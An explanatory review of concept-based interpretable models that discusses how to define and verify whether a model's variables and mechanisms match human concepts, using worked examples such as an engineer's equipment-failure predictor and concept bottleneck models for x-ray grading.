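# Guarantees that an interpretable model's variables and mechanisms match human concepts, and how to verify them

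## Predicting through human concepts

Concept-based models are machine-learning models that compute their output from intermediate quantities people have names for. Given a knee x-ray, such a model first predicts findings like "bone spur" or "narrow joint space" and then computes an arthritis grade from them. A radiologist can read the predicted findings, correct one that looks wrong and see whether the grade changes. An ordinary neural network computes the grade from pixels through a long series of unnamed numbers, so the radiologist has no comparable findings to read or correct.

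The benefit depends on the variables being named correctly. A variable labeled "bone spur" may respond to bone spurs or to something that happened to accompany them in the training images. Variable alignment means that a model variable has the meaning of the human concept it is named after. Mechanism alignment means that the rules connecting the variables are ones the user accepts or can reason with. A model can have either property without the other, and a high score on the final task does not establish either.

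### The engineer and the failing machine

De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, explain the problem with an example from industrial monitoring. A deep network predicts equipment failure from a sequence of temperature readings. It converts the readings into vectors of numbers, updates these vectors at each time step and computes a prediction from the result. The engineer responsible for the machine thinks instead of overheating (the temperature exceeds a critical threshold), thermal stress (the cumulative exposure to high temperatures) and degradation (the wear that this stress causes). When the network predicts imminent failure, its internal vectors don't help her decide what to do.

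Two kinds of opacity can get in the engineer's way. Structural opacity is the difficulty of understanding which operations the model applies, in which order and with which weights. Semantic opacity is the difficulty of saying what the quantities and steps in that computation mean in the terms an expert uses. A model can have semantic opacity without structural opacity. For example, a model might multiply its current internal vector by a fixed matrix to get the next one. This update is easy to write down and analyze mathematically, but if the vector's entries correspond to nothing the engineer knows, she learns nothing about her machine. Even if she knows what each variable means, the relationships between them may still be opaque. A model might represent temperature, thermal stress and degradation separately but relate them through a dense neural network, in which case she could inspect each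 value but not how one had influenced another.

Some researchers consider a model interpretable if its computation is simple or analysable. De Felice and colleagues argue that this is enough only when the inputs are already the quantities the expert reasons with, which is often true of physical equations but seldom of physiological or financial signals. Other researchers would keep the opaque model and explain it afterwards. De Felice and colleagues object that an explanation method is a second model, with no guarantee that the patterns it extracts are the ones the first model uses. That objection is sound, but it does not show that the variables in concept-based models match the concepts they are named after. Even if a model is built so that its output must use a variable called "thermal stress", that variable may not measure thermal stress.

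The paper also sketches a possible interpretable version of the failure predictor. Overheating is a threshold test on the current temperature. A neural network estimates thermal stress from the temperature history, one function carries the stress forward to the next time step, and another computes degradation from stress. A linear layer then combines the three concepts into a failure score by taking a weighted sum. The training set must include values for the concepts as well as temperatures and failures.

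### Concepts, mechanisms and the factorisation

In this literature, a concept is a random variable whose values mean something to the intended user. It can be binary (overheating or not), a category (wing colour) or a real number (amount of thermal stress). A mechanism is a rule by which some variables determine others. It is usually written as a conditional probability distribution, which gives the probability of each output value for each value of the inputs. A fixed formula is the special case in which, for each value of the inputs, a single output value has probability 1.

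A concept-based model has two main parts. The concept encoder maps the raw input x to the concepts c, and the inference layer maps the concepts to the output Y. For any three such quantities, the chain rule of probability gives

P(Y, c | x) = P(Y | c, x) P(c | x).

The model then adds an assumption, that Y is independent of the input once the concepts are known. Under that assumption x drops out of the first factor:

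P(Y, c | x) = P(Y | c) P(c | x).

Here P(c | x) is the encoder and P(Y | c) is the inference layer. Summing over the possible concept values gives the probability of the output alone. Suppose overheating is the only concept, and the encoder gives it a probability of 0.9 for some run of readings. If the inference layer gives failure a probability of 0.5 with overheating and 0.02 without, the predicted probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.452. Any other run of readings for which the encoder gives 0.9 gets the same prediction, however different its temperature curve.

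The independence assumption can be read as a statement about the model or about the world. A designer can make it true of the model by giving the inference layer no input except the concepts. It is true of the world only if the chosen concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the output, which the model's design can't ensure. For example, a coolant leak might leave a trace in the temperature curve that none of the engineer's three concepts captures. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), explains that the model then either loses this information and predicts less well, or encodes it in the concept values and distorts their meaning, which is called concept leakage. Some designers instead add a side channel, a path from input to output that bypasses the named concepts. This can restore accuracy, but the factorisation above then no longer describes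 the model.

Traditional concept-based models also assume that the concepts are independent of one another given the input, so P(c | x) is a product with one factor per concept. This assumption fits the machine poorly because degradation results from stress. Newer designs arrange the concepts in a directed graph. The encoder predicts some concepts from the input, and the model computes the rest from their parents in the graph, as the sketch above does with degradation.

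### The original concept bottleneck model

Systems in 2009 already recognised faces and identified animals by first predicting attributes that humans understand. Neural networks trained directly from input to output later overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea and named its standard form, the concept bottleneck model, in which the output depends on the input only through the predicted concepts.

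They took an existing network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a term to the training loss (the number that training minimises) that penalised each unit for departing from its concept label. They compared three ways of training the encoder and the inference layer. In independent training, the inference layer learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the encoder is trained first, and the inference layer then learns from its predictions. Joint training fits both parts at once, minimising the task loss plus the concept loss times a weight λ.

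One test task was to grade osteoarthritis from x-rays on a four-level scale, using 36,369 data points and ten clinical concepts. The other was to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to, using 11,788 photographs and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The jointly trained bottleneck had a slightly smaller typical error than the standard network on the x-rays, 0.418 grade points against 0.441, but misclassified more of the bird test images, 19.9% against 17.5%. Bottleneck models trained independently or sequentially got about 24% of the birds wrong, so the bottleneck's effect on accuracy depended a good deal on the task and the training scheme.

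The bottleneck allows concept intervention, which means setting a predicted concept to a chosen value and observing the output. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the ten predicted x-ray concepts with the radiologists' values, the grading error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They cautioned that such an edit shows how the model's output responds to the model's variable, not what would happen to a patient. Swelling may help to predict arthritis without causing it, and a bottleneck model will still use the correlation.

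### The field in 2026

The 2020 model needed a concept label for every training example, which is expensive when radiologists provide the labels. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a proposal for organising the concept layer, models trained on paired images and text removed this requirement. The most common starting point is now CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. A designer can write a phrase such as "has a red wing", or have a language model write it, and use its match with the image as the concept value. Knab and colleagues note that this may only replace the need for annotations with the assumption that the pretrained model connects words and images in the intended way.

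The literature has grown quickly. Of the more than 100 works that Knab and colleagues reviewed, two date from 2020, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. Over 80% of the papers use only images, and just a handful use time series such as the engineer's temperatures. Linear inference layers are by far the most popular, and most models represent a concept as a continuous score rather than a yes or no.

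The survey separates two questions that earlier work tended to conflate. Concept semantics concerns which concepts a model should use and what they mean, while concept grounding is about how the model links each concept to patterns in the data. Several tests of grounding exist but, according to the survey, there is no standard protocol. User studies are scarce, and they often test whether the concept names make sense to people, which is a much easier test than whether people can use the explanations to find an error.

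*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, a paper for the computer-vision conference CVPR, reports that recent bottleneck models bypass the concepts entirely because of what it calls the linearity problem, and proposes adding a non-linear layer after the concept scores to fix this. It also lists an accuracy gap to opaque models among the field's unsolved limitations, although Koh and colleagues had found little or no gap on their x-rays six years earlier.

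### Four strengths of claim

De Felice and colleagues ask everyone who proposes a new model, including those with no particular interest in interpretability, to report more than accuracy. They want authors to state which alignments with human concepts the model can guarantee, for its variables and for its mechanisms, and how they ensure them. They argue for this as good practice and offer no experiment to show that such statements would improve anything. The case for it is still strong, because accuracy is poor evidence of alignment. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introductory paper, describes joint reasoning shortcuts, in which a model gets the labels right with the wrong concepts, the wrong rules or both.

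Published claims that a model's concepts align with human concepts come in at least four strengths, and the same words ("the model's concepts are interpretable") can describe any of them. An author therefore has to say how strong each claim is.

In a concept bottleneck model, the inference layer receives only the predicted concepts, so the output can depend on the input only through them. This is true for any dataset, and a reader can check it from the architecture. However, it does not establish what the predicted values mean.

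Other claims can be proved under certain assumptions about the data and the model. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove one such theorem in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They assume that the input determines the true concepts without ambiguity, that the true concepts determine the label, and that spreading probability across concept values does not improve the inference layer's predictions. If, in addition, no unintended deterministic combination of concepts and rules fits the training labels, then every model with a perfect fit has the intended concepts and the intended rule, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. This last condition holds for learning to add two handwritten digits, but not for learning only whether the sum is odd. On the odd-or-even task, one of their models scored 0.99 out of 1 for its labels and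 0.07 for its concepts.

A measurement on held-out data is weaker, but it is what most readers will encounter. Koh and colleagues report that their bird models got about 3% of attribute predictions wrong on test images. That figure holds for images like those in the test set and labels like those in the dataset. The researchers had cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. A model could therefore score well by recognising the species and supplying its typical attributes, without responding to the wing in the photograph.

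A property that the training loss only encourages is the weakest of the four. The joint bottleneck's concept loss pushes each unit towards its label, but the task loss also shapes the units, and λ sets the relative weight of the two losses. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the x-rays, the loss still included the concept term, but the concepts were less well aligned, and replacing them with their true values made the grade predictions slightly worse.

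A guarantee in the strict sense is a claim that follows from stated assumptions, and only a construction or a proof gives one. A single model will usually have guarantees for some variables and weaker assurances for others. In the engineer's failure predictor, overheating is a threshold test on the temperature, so it matches her concept as long as the designer has used her threshold. Thermal stress is the output of a neural network, and only a loss term ties it to the concept it is named after. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that constraints built into the architecture give guarantees but can leave a model too rigid to fit the data, while penalties in the loss keep it flexible but provide weaker assurance.

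## When a model's variable matches a human concept

A variable called "thermal stress" could match the engineer's concept in several senses. It might take the same value as her concept on every run of readings, rise and fall with the concept on a different scale, or merely contain enough information for someone to work the concept out. Researchers have used "alignment" for all three, and a variable that meets one definition can fail another.

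Suppose the engineer's machine has a vibration sensor as well as a thermometer. She grades thermal stress from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) and vibration as 0 or 1, and either can change without the other. The model has a variable Z that its designer named "thermal stress". The definitions differ on what Z may compute from stress and vibration and still match the concept of thermal stress.

### Equality with the concept

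The strictest definition comes from De Felice and colleagues. Ideally the variable and the concept would be equal at all times with probability 1, but this is generally impossible to verify, because any test covers only a finite sample of inputs. They therefore ask for equality given a particular sequence of readings. If C is the engineer's concept, then at every time t

P(Zₜ = Cₜ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1.

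In the example, Z must always equal the number she would say. A variable can meet this condition on one run of readings and fail it on another, so a designer who claims alignment for the whole model has to show that the condition holds on every run the model may be given.

The definition also assumes that the readings determine the concept, so that it could in principle be computed from them. This is true of overheating, which depends only on the temperature and a threshold, but it is often false in medicine. If one bone hides another in an x-ray, the image does not determine whether there is a bone spur, so no variable computed from that image is guaranteed to equal the concept. A model can at best give the right probability of a spur.

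### The name-transfer test

If a model's variable had to equal a human concept to match it, a variable that measures stress from 0 to 30 instead of 0 to 3 would fail, although an engineer could easily read it. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) proposes a definition that accepts such a variable. Under this definition, the variable matches if a person could transfer the name of her own concept to it without changing what the name means.

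In one thought experiment, an engineer has a knob for each factor in the world, such as stress or vibration. She turns the stress knob, leaves the vibration knob alone and watches the model's variables. If she can tell which variable corresponds to the stress knob and how another turn will change that variable, she can name it "stress". Nobody has such knobs for a real machine, so researchers instead give the model examples with known concept values and look for a variable that changes with those values.

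Formally, each variable M that is supposed to be interpretable must be a function of one factor G and some independent noise N, written M = μ(G, N), and must meet two conditions. First, as long as G stays fixed, forcing the other factors to change must not change M. Second, the average of M over the noise must always increase or always decrease as G increases.

In the example, Z = 10 × stress passes both conditions. So does Z = 3 − stress, because the second condition allows either direction. This is a weakness for yes-or-no concepts, because a variable named "overheating" satisfies the definition even if it is 1 when the machine is cool and 0 when it is hot. An engineer who relied on the name would think a hot machine was cool, though she would notice the reversal if she changed the variable. Anyone who claims alignment in this sense should therefore also state the direction.

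When a model's variables meet the two conditions, a user needs far fewer examples to find out which variable matches which concept. Suppose she has ten independent yes-or-no concepts. With about ten examples, she can change each concept once and see which variable changes. If the variables instead hold the same information in some arbitrary code, Marconato and colleagues calculate that matching them to her concepts might take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 examples.

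The effects of adjusting a model's variables are harder to predict when the matching concepts influence one another. Marconato and colleagues give the example of metal that changes colour as it heats up. If a model has separate variables for temperature and colour, both will change when someone heats the metal, as a person would expect. But if someone edits the temperature variable directly, the colour variable may not change, because the model may compute it straight from the image. Marconato and colleagues conclude that aligned variables are not enough for name transfer if the causal relations among them differ greatly from those among the user's concepts.

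### Why disentanglement is weaker than alignment

Researchers have often linked interpretability to disentanglement, the property that each model variable responds to only one underlying factor. Marconato and colleagues prove that, if the noise terms are independent, disentanglement is equivalent to the first of their two conditions, so it does not cover the second.

Suppose Z takes the values 2, 0, 3 and 1 when stress is 0, 1, 2 and 3. Vibration has no effect on Z, so Z is disentangled. But as the engineer steadily increases stress, Z falls, then rises, then falls again, and she can't predict the next value without a lookup table. She could memorise a table with four levels, but she couldn't follow Z if stress were continuous and the model shuffled its values in the same way.

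A disentangled variable can also lose information. If Z is 0 for the two lower levels of stress and 1 for the two higher ones, it still depends only on stress, but its value doesn't show whether the machine is under mild stress or none. A variable can therefore score well on a numerical measure of disentanglement and still have either fault, unless the measure also accounts for how simple the relationship between the variable and the concept is.

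### Relabelling and translation

Monotonicity makes sense only for values that have an order. Wing colour has no order, and a model will usually represent it with a group of units, one for each colour. A model might also store an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks of it as left–right and up–down. For these cases, Marconato and colleagues match groups of variables to groups of concepts. The model may mix variables within a group but not across groups, and the mapping must be invertible, so that each state of the concepts can be recovered from the variables.

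Marconato and colleagues also require the mapping to be simulatable, meaning that a person can predict how the model's variables will change. A rotation of the coordinates is easy to follow, but a conformal map, which preserves angles but can bend straight lines, may be too hard to follow even though it is invertible. Putting "nose shape" and "sky colour" in one group would not help, since a change to either could then alter the variables for both. They acknowledge that what a person can simulate depends on that person, and suggest user studies to find out.

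Without the simulatability requirement, the definition becomes equality up to reordering and invertible relabelling. Mathematicians often accept something like this when they prove that training data determine a model's concepts. The scrambled variable meets this weaker definition because a table with four rows undoes the scrambling. This is harmless in a proof about information, but it is a problem for the engineer until someone gives her the table.

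De Felice and colleagues briefly mention that when a variable and a concept take different kinds of values, a translation function τ can convert the variable's values into the concept's. The definition then requires τ(Zₜ) = Cₜ. They have in mind concepts that are coarser than the variable, as when the model computes stress to three decimal places and the engineer thinks in four levels. But they set no limit on τ, so almost any variable can satisfy the definition. For example, if Z is stress plus four times vibration, a function that subtracts 4 from every value above 3 recovers the stress level, even though Z mixes two factors. The raw temperature readings would also pass, because the definition assumes that the readings determine the concept, so some function computes the concept from them and can serve as τ. Anyone who relies on translation needs to specify which translations are allowed.

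The table applies each definition of alignment to the example, assuming no noise. Without noise, any variable that meets a stricter definition also meets the looser ones.

| Value of Z at stress 0, 1, 2, 3 | Equality | Disentangled | Disentangled and monotonic | Disentangled and invertible | Equal after some translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
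| 3, 2, 1, 0 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2, 0, 3, 1 | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, plus 4 if there is vibration | no | no | no | no | yes |

One way to restrict translations is to require that they preserve meaning. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) treats a concept as a set of labels paired with a set of objects. The objects are exactly those that all the labels fit, and the labels are exactly those that fit all the objects. A translation is sound if the translated label fits the same objects as the original. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound. Translating it as "unum" ("one") is not, because some red things aren't the number one.

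Even a translation that is consistent in this way can reverse what the names mean. In an example by Barbiero and colleagues, a model decides whether a number is even using two variables with Latin names, "nulla" (none) and "unum" (one). Given a zero, the model sets "nulla" to 0, "unum" to 1 and its output "par" (even) to 1. Translating "nulla" as "one", "unum" as "zero" and "par" as "even" gives a correct English description of the input as not one, zero, and even. The translation fits the way the model uses its variables, and a person who applied her own rule for even numbers to the translated concepts would reach the model's answer. But it swaps the meanings of the two number words, so a reader of Latin who trusted the original names would believe that the model had seen a one and called it even.

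Barbiero and colleagues point out that the data and the model can allow several such translations, and that the model's behaviour then doesn't show which one is aligned. Someone has to supply additional information. A designer can fix the translation before training, usually by training each variable on labels for its concept. Or she can train a probe afterwards, a small model that predicts a human concept from the internal variables, and rename the variables based on the probe's results. In the Latin example, she would swap the two names. Both methods need examples in which a person has already labelled the zeros and ones.

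In a later ICML workshop paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) require an interpretable model's variables to have the same semantics as the user's. They claim that concept bottleneck models meet this requirement by construction, because these models have to use concepts from the user's conceptual space. This claim is too strong, because a bottleneck does not determine what its units mean. Marconato and colleagues note that even full concept labels do not stop information about one concept from leaking into another.

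The 2026 paper also uses "concept alignment" for the process of fitting a model's parameters to concept labels. A designer can perform alignment in that sense without achieving the property defined in this section.

### Keeping the meaning over time

A forecasting model has a further way to go wrong. It computes the next value of thermal stress from the present one, then the value after that from its own result, and a variable that starts out as thermal stress may have stopped tracking it several steps later. De Felice and colleagues therefore distinguish instantaneous concepts, which describe the system up to the present, from dynamic concepts, whose future values the user wants to predict. Overheating could be instantaneous and thermal stress dynamic. For dynamic concepts the definition requires

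P(Zₜ₊₁ = Cₜ₊₁ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1.

The value the model carries forward must equal the concept's value at the next step. De Felice and colleagues say that static models have no equivalent requirement.

Again, the readings so far must determine the concept, which is a stronger assumption for its next value than for its current one. If the next value of thermal stress includes heat that the machine has yet to absorb, past temperatures don't determine it. For the condition to hold exactly, either the future temperature must be perfectly predictable or the engineer must define the next value by the exposure already recorded.

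The definition also assumes that the human concept stays constant. If the engineer installs a part that tolerates more heat and raises her critical threshold, "overheating" now means something different to her, while the model's variable still uses the old threshold. De Felice and colleagues make this assumption because, they argue, a constant meaning lets people intervene reliably on a deployed model. They leave changing concepts to future research.

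To train a forecasting model they suggest a loss with three terms:

L = α L_task + β L_concept + γ L_prop.

The first term compares the model's output, such as its failure prediction, with what happened. The second compares the concepts the encoder extracts from the input with their labels. The third, the propagation term, compares the concept values the model has carried forward with the labels for the later time step. The weights α, β and γ set how much each kind of error counts. De Felice and colleagues warn that without the propagation term, concepts can generally drift over time even if the model predicts them accurately at each separate step.

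De Felice and colleagues present the propagation term as speculation and report no experiment with it. They write that it "enforces" consistency over time, but their guidelines for practitioners more accurately class it as a soft constraint. Like the concept loss in a jointly trained bottleneck, it encourages alignment but does not guarantee it. Even a small error on the training runs does not ensure a small error on new ones.

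They also remark that alignment could decay exponentially without the requirement on future values. Suppose, for illustration, that a variable that matches its concept at one step has a 98% chance of still matching it at the next, and that the steps are independent. The chance that it matches throughout 30 steps is then 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. With a 99.9% chance per step, it would be about 97%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A few difficult runs may account for most of them, which would make the average better than this calculation suggests, or one wrong value may make the next more likely to be wrong.

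An engineer who looks one step ahead, with a model that estimates stress from each new reading, faces only the 2% in this calculation. If her model runs 30 steps ahead without new readings, she faces the 45%. Authors should therefore report a forecasting model's concept accuracy at the horizon people will use. This requires concept labels at later time steps, although De Felice and colleagues suggest that labelling every nth step may be enough.

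Drift also undermines corrections. If the engineer corrects today's stress value, an aligned model can update all its later estimates without further help from her. But if the variable no longer represents thermal stress by next week, her correction will update estimates of something else.

### Whose concepts count

All these definitions compare the model with a particular person's concepts. Marconato and colleagues observe that a doctor may need the term "intraepithelial" in an explanation that a patient would find meaningless. They also distinguish a person's concepts from the factors that produce the data. Biological processes determine how a ripening apple looks, but most people judge ripeness by redness. A colour-blind person may be unable to distinguish wavelengths that differ in the image. A model could therefore recover the causes of its data perfectly and still have variables that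 its user doesn't understand.

Concept labels usually come from a public dataset, crowd-workers or, more recently, a language model. High accuracy on these labels shows agreement with their source, which may have used a familiar word in a different sense from the user. Crowd-workers are also of little help with concepts that take medical training to recognise. Marconato and colleagues suggest training first on generic labels and then adjusting the model with a small number of labels from the intended user, or asking that user only about the concepts that seem least aligned. The second approach requires estimating alignment without a full set of labels, which they admit nobody yet knows how to do well.

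Marconato and colleagues argue that perfect alignment between a model's variables and its user's concepts is neither sufficient nor necessary for the user to understand the model. It isn't sufficient because users can still misread an explanation if they are inattentive or have too much information in front of them. It isn't necessary because people can communicate without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and a small mismatch between a model and its user should likewise rarely matter. How large a mismatch is tolerable depends on the application.

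Alignment may also be unnecessary for values that never come up. If a model only sorts apples into ripe and unripe, its colour variable has to be right about red but needn't be right about blue. This is reasonable for apples, but a designer should be careful about applying it to other cases. Severe thermal stress, for example, may hardly ever occur in the engineer's data, but it is the value she most needs the model to get right. A designer who claims alignment over a limited range should choose that range based on what the user will have to decide, rather than on which values were common in training.

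### Concepts that people do not have

A model may benefit from distinctions for which people have no word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts. If that is right, a model restricted to familiar concepts may have an incomplete set, which leads to lower accuracy or leakage.

"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" proposes making up new words, some for human concepts that people want to teach to machines and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise. As a proof of concept, the paper introduces one word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes them more varied.

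This reply is compatible with the definitions above. Once a person has learned what a new word refers to, it is one of her concepts, and she can test whether a variable matches it. The two demonstrations support the idea that a new word can steer a model, but they give much less support to the idea that people can learn a concept that only the machine had, because people already understood length and variety.

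People have to notice that a concept is missing before they can name it. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for cases where an unknown concept makes the known ones appear to contradict each other. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one to grow as the other shrinks, but diving into the ocean reduces both. The two distances don't make sense together until the traveller has the missing concept, depth.

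The formal test checks whether the signs of three relationships conflict. At the surface, the two distances are negatively related. Each is also negatively related to depth, since going down shortens both, so they should be positively related to each other. The signs therefore conflict. Parisini and colleagues call a pair of known concepts frustrated if some third direction in the model's internal representation produces such a conflict. They find candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal vectors into features without using concept labels. They then compare each candidate with the known concepts, giving more weight to differences that affect the model's prediction.

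Parisini and colleagues tested this on a simulated task of predicting whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. The model was given the two polar distances but had no concept of depth. Across 50 simulations of each kind, the frustration score was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (p = 0.005), as it should have been. An ordinary geometric comparison, which ignores the prediction task, did not distinguish the two (p = 0.12). They also report that frustration occurs in real language and vision tasks, and that adding the missing concept to the interpretable model reorganised its other concepts to better match human reasoning.

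In the traveller's case, both distance variables could be perfectly aligned by the strictest definition, and the model would still be confusing. Checking each variable separately would not reveal the problem, because the problem is that the set of concepts is incomplete. Fixing it requires extending the set, but the test only identifies a direction in the model's representation, and a person has to work out what that direction means. That was easy in the simulation because the researchers had put depth there themselves.

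## When a model's mechanism matches human reasoning

A model can use variables that all match the engineer's concepts and still combine them in a way that doesn't match her reasoning. It might predict less degradation as thermal stress rises, which contradicts what she knows about machines. It might also compute degradation with a formula of thousands of terms, which could be correct but which she couldn't follow. Mechanism alignment therefore requires a mechanism that agrees with what she knows and that she can follow.

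### The admissible set

De Felice and colleagues start from the observation that people usually have only partial knowledge of a mechanism. The engineer may not know the formula that connects stress to degradation, but she can rule some formulas out. The mechanisms that satisfy her constraints form the admissible set, M⁽ʰ⁾, where h stands for the human. A mechanism that computes V_out from V_in is aligned if

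P(V_out | V_in) ∈ M⁽ʰ⁾.

Suppose she has a handbook law that degradation equals 0.2 times the square of the stress. Her set then contains a single mechanism. If she trusts the form of the law but not the coefficient, the set contains every positive multiple of the squared stress. If she knows only that vibration plays no part, she can require that degradation not depend on it, which is a sparsity constraint. If she knows only that more stress never means less degradation, the set contains every non-decreasing function.

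A claim of mechanism alignment means little until its author states which mechanisms the user accepts. If the user accepts every mechanism, then every mechanism is aligned. A model that ignores stress and always returns the same degradation satisfies the loosest of these constraints, that degradation never decreases as stress increases.

It is also easy to write a constraint that doesn't capture the knowledge behind it. De Felice and colleagues suggest that the function g, which carries thermal stress forward to the next time step, should be non-decreasing, to reflect that thermal damage is irreversible. But irreversibility requires that the next value be at least as large as the present one, g(s) ≥ s. A function that halves the stress at every step is also non-decreasing, because more stress now still means more stress later, yet the accumulated damage would soon fade away.

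### The exclusive-or example

Constraints can also describe what a user is able to follow. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this in their 2026 workshop paper with a probabilistic exclusive-or, a mechanism whose output is likely when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the engineer's machine has two thermometers on the same part, and x₁ and x₂ are 1 when the corresponding thermometer shows overheating. If only one of them does, a sensor is probably faulty. The model computes the probability of a fault as

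P(Y = 1 | x₁, x₂) = σ(α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns a score s into a probability that always increases with s. In this example, α = 4 and β = −2.

A student can reason only with linear-logistic models, whose score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. A researcher can also reason with piecewise-linear scores of the form a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃ max{0, x₁ + x₂ − 1} + b. The input (x₁, x₂) has only four possible values.

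| x₁, x₂ | Model's score | Fault probability | Student's score | Researcher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −2 | 0.12 | b | b |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0.88 | w₁ + b | a₁ + b |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 0.88 | w₂ + b | a₂ + b |
| 1, 1 | −2 | 0.12 | w₁ + w₂ + b | a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + b |

Different scores always give different probabilities, so the student has to match all four scores. The first three rows force b = −2 and w₁ = w₂ = 4. Her score for the last row is then 6, which makes a fault almost certain, while the model gives it a low probability. Changing her scores on the other rows can't fix this, because in any linear score the values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the model those two sums are 2β and 2α + 2β, which are equal only if α is 0 and the thermometers make no difference. The researcher can match every row with a₁ = a₂ = 4, a₃ = −8 and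 b = −2.

The mechanism is therefore aligned with the researcher's reasoning but not the student's, even if both know exactly what x₁ and x₂ mean. The student could memorise the four rows, but Barbiero and colleagues point out that someone can check a model's outputs without understanding how it works internally.

The model matches the researcher's formula only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but many concept-based models pass on a probability instead. If both inputs are 0.5, the model gives a score of 0 and a fault probability of 0.5, while the researcher's formula gives a score of 2 and a fault probability of 0.88. Authors should say which concept values their claim covers.

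A designer who wants to serve the student could change the concepts. With a concept d for "the thermometers disagree", the score becomes 4d − 2, which is linear. This moves the difficulty to the encoder, which now has to predict d correctly. De Felice and colleagues call mechanism alignment orthogonal to concept alignment, and neither implies the other, but in practice the choice of concepts strongly affects how simple the mechanism can be.

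### Admissible mechanisms and true ones

An admissible mechanism only has to satisfy the user. Bortolotti and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the inference layer must apply the rule that produced the labels. They allow the model's concepts to differ from the true ones by a reordering P and a relabelling ψ of each concept's values, as long as the inference layer undoes both changes first. If r is the learned inference layer and r* the true rule, the condition is

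r(c) = r*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

The reversed "overheating" variable is 1 when the machine is cool, so an inference layer that meets this condition must predict failure when the variable is 0. An engineer who requires failure to become more likely as "overheating" goes up would reject that layer, although the model as a whole reasons correctly. She should therefore check what the variables mean before she judges the mechanism.

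When the concepts are named correctly, Bortolotti and colleagues' condition leaves only the true rule, but the user may not be able to follow that rule. For example, a sensor-fault model that uses the true exclusive-or rule meets the condition but is misaligned for a student who can't follow exclusive-or.

An admissible mechanism can also be false. If the handbook law is right and the model has learned 0.02 times the squared stress instead of 0.2, its function still increases with stress. But at the highest stress level, 3, the true degradation is 1.8 and the model's value is 0.18, so an engineer who relied on that value might leave a worn part in the machine. Checking the model's values against labels for degradation would reveal the error, but checking its failure predictions may not, because the final linear layer can compensate by giving degradation ten times the weight.

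A rule can also be correct on all the training cases but wrong on cases that training left out. In one version of Bortolotti and colleagues' odd-or-even task, the training pairs never have an even digit before an odd one. Suppose the model reads both digits correctly but calls the sum odd only if the first digit is odd and the second is even. It gets every training label right and every omitted pair wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues found that when the concepts are right and the rule is wrong, the cause is often simplicity bias, a tendency to learn rules much simpler than the true one. A user who asks only for a simple rule would accept this one.

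Sometimes the user's constraint is itself mistaken. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a paper on synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, tested a constraint that forbade a negative weight on one concept, "has knees". Training set the weight to zero, which suggests it would otherwise have been negative. The constrained model was only slightly less accurate in training. Its concept detector was no better than chance at recognising knees, so ignoring them helped at first. But once a person corrected every concept, the constrained model gained only 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy and the unconstrained model about 8, which put the unconstrained model ahead. This is one constraint on one synthetic task, but it shows that a model can satisfy its user's constraint and still lose most of the benefit of concept intervention, with almost no sign of this in its training accuracy.

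### The four combinations

Variables and mechanisms can each be aligned or misaligned, which gives four kinds of failure predictor.

| | Mechanisms aligned | Mechanisms misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Variables aligned** | Overheating, stress and degradation match the engineer's concepts, and functions she accepts connect them | The same three concepts, connected by a dense neural network |
| **Variables misaligned** | A linear update that satisfies known physical constraints but acts on numbers with no meaning to her | An ordinary deep network |

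The dense network belongs in the right-hand column only if her constraints include being able to follow the computation. If she requires only that degradation never fall as stress rises, a dense network might count as aligned under the definition, although she couldn't see this by looking at the weights.

A model is most misleading when its mechanisms are acceptable but its misaligned variables have familiar names. Suppose the variable called "thermal stress" actually tracks vibration. The engineer reads that degradation rises with thermal stress, as she expects, and has no reason to look further.

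### Whether transparent mechanisms are enough

Researchers who ask only for simple or analysable computation would call the linear update interpretable as it stands, along with several established methods. Koopman models map a complicated system into a space where its state changes linearly. Physics-informed neural networks include physical laws or symmetries as constraints in training. Symbolic regression searches for a short equation that fits the data.

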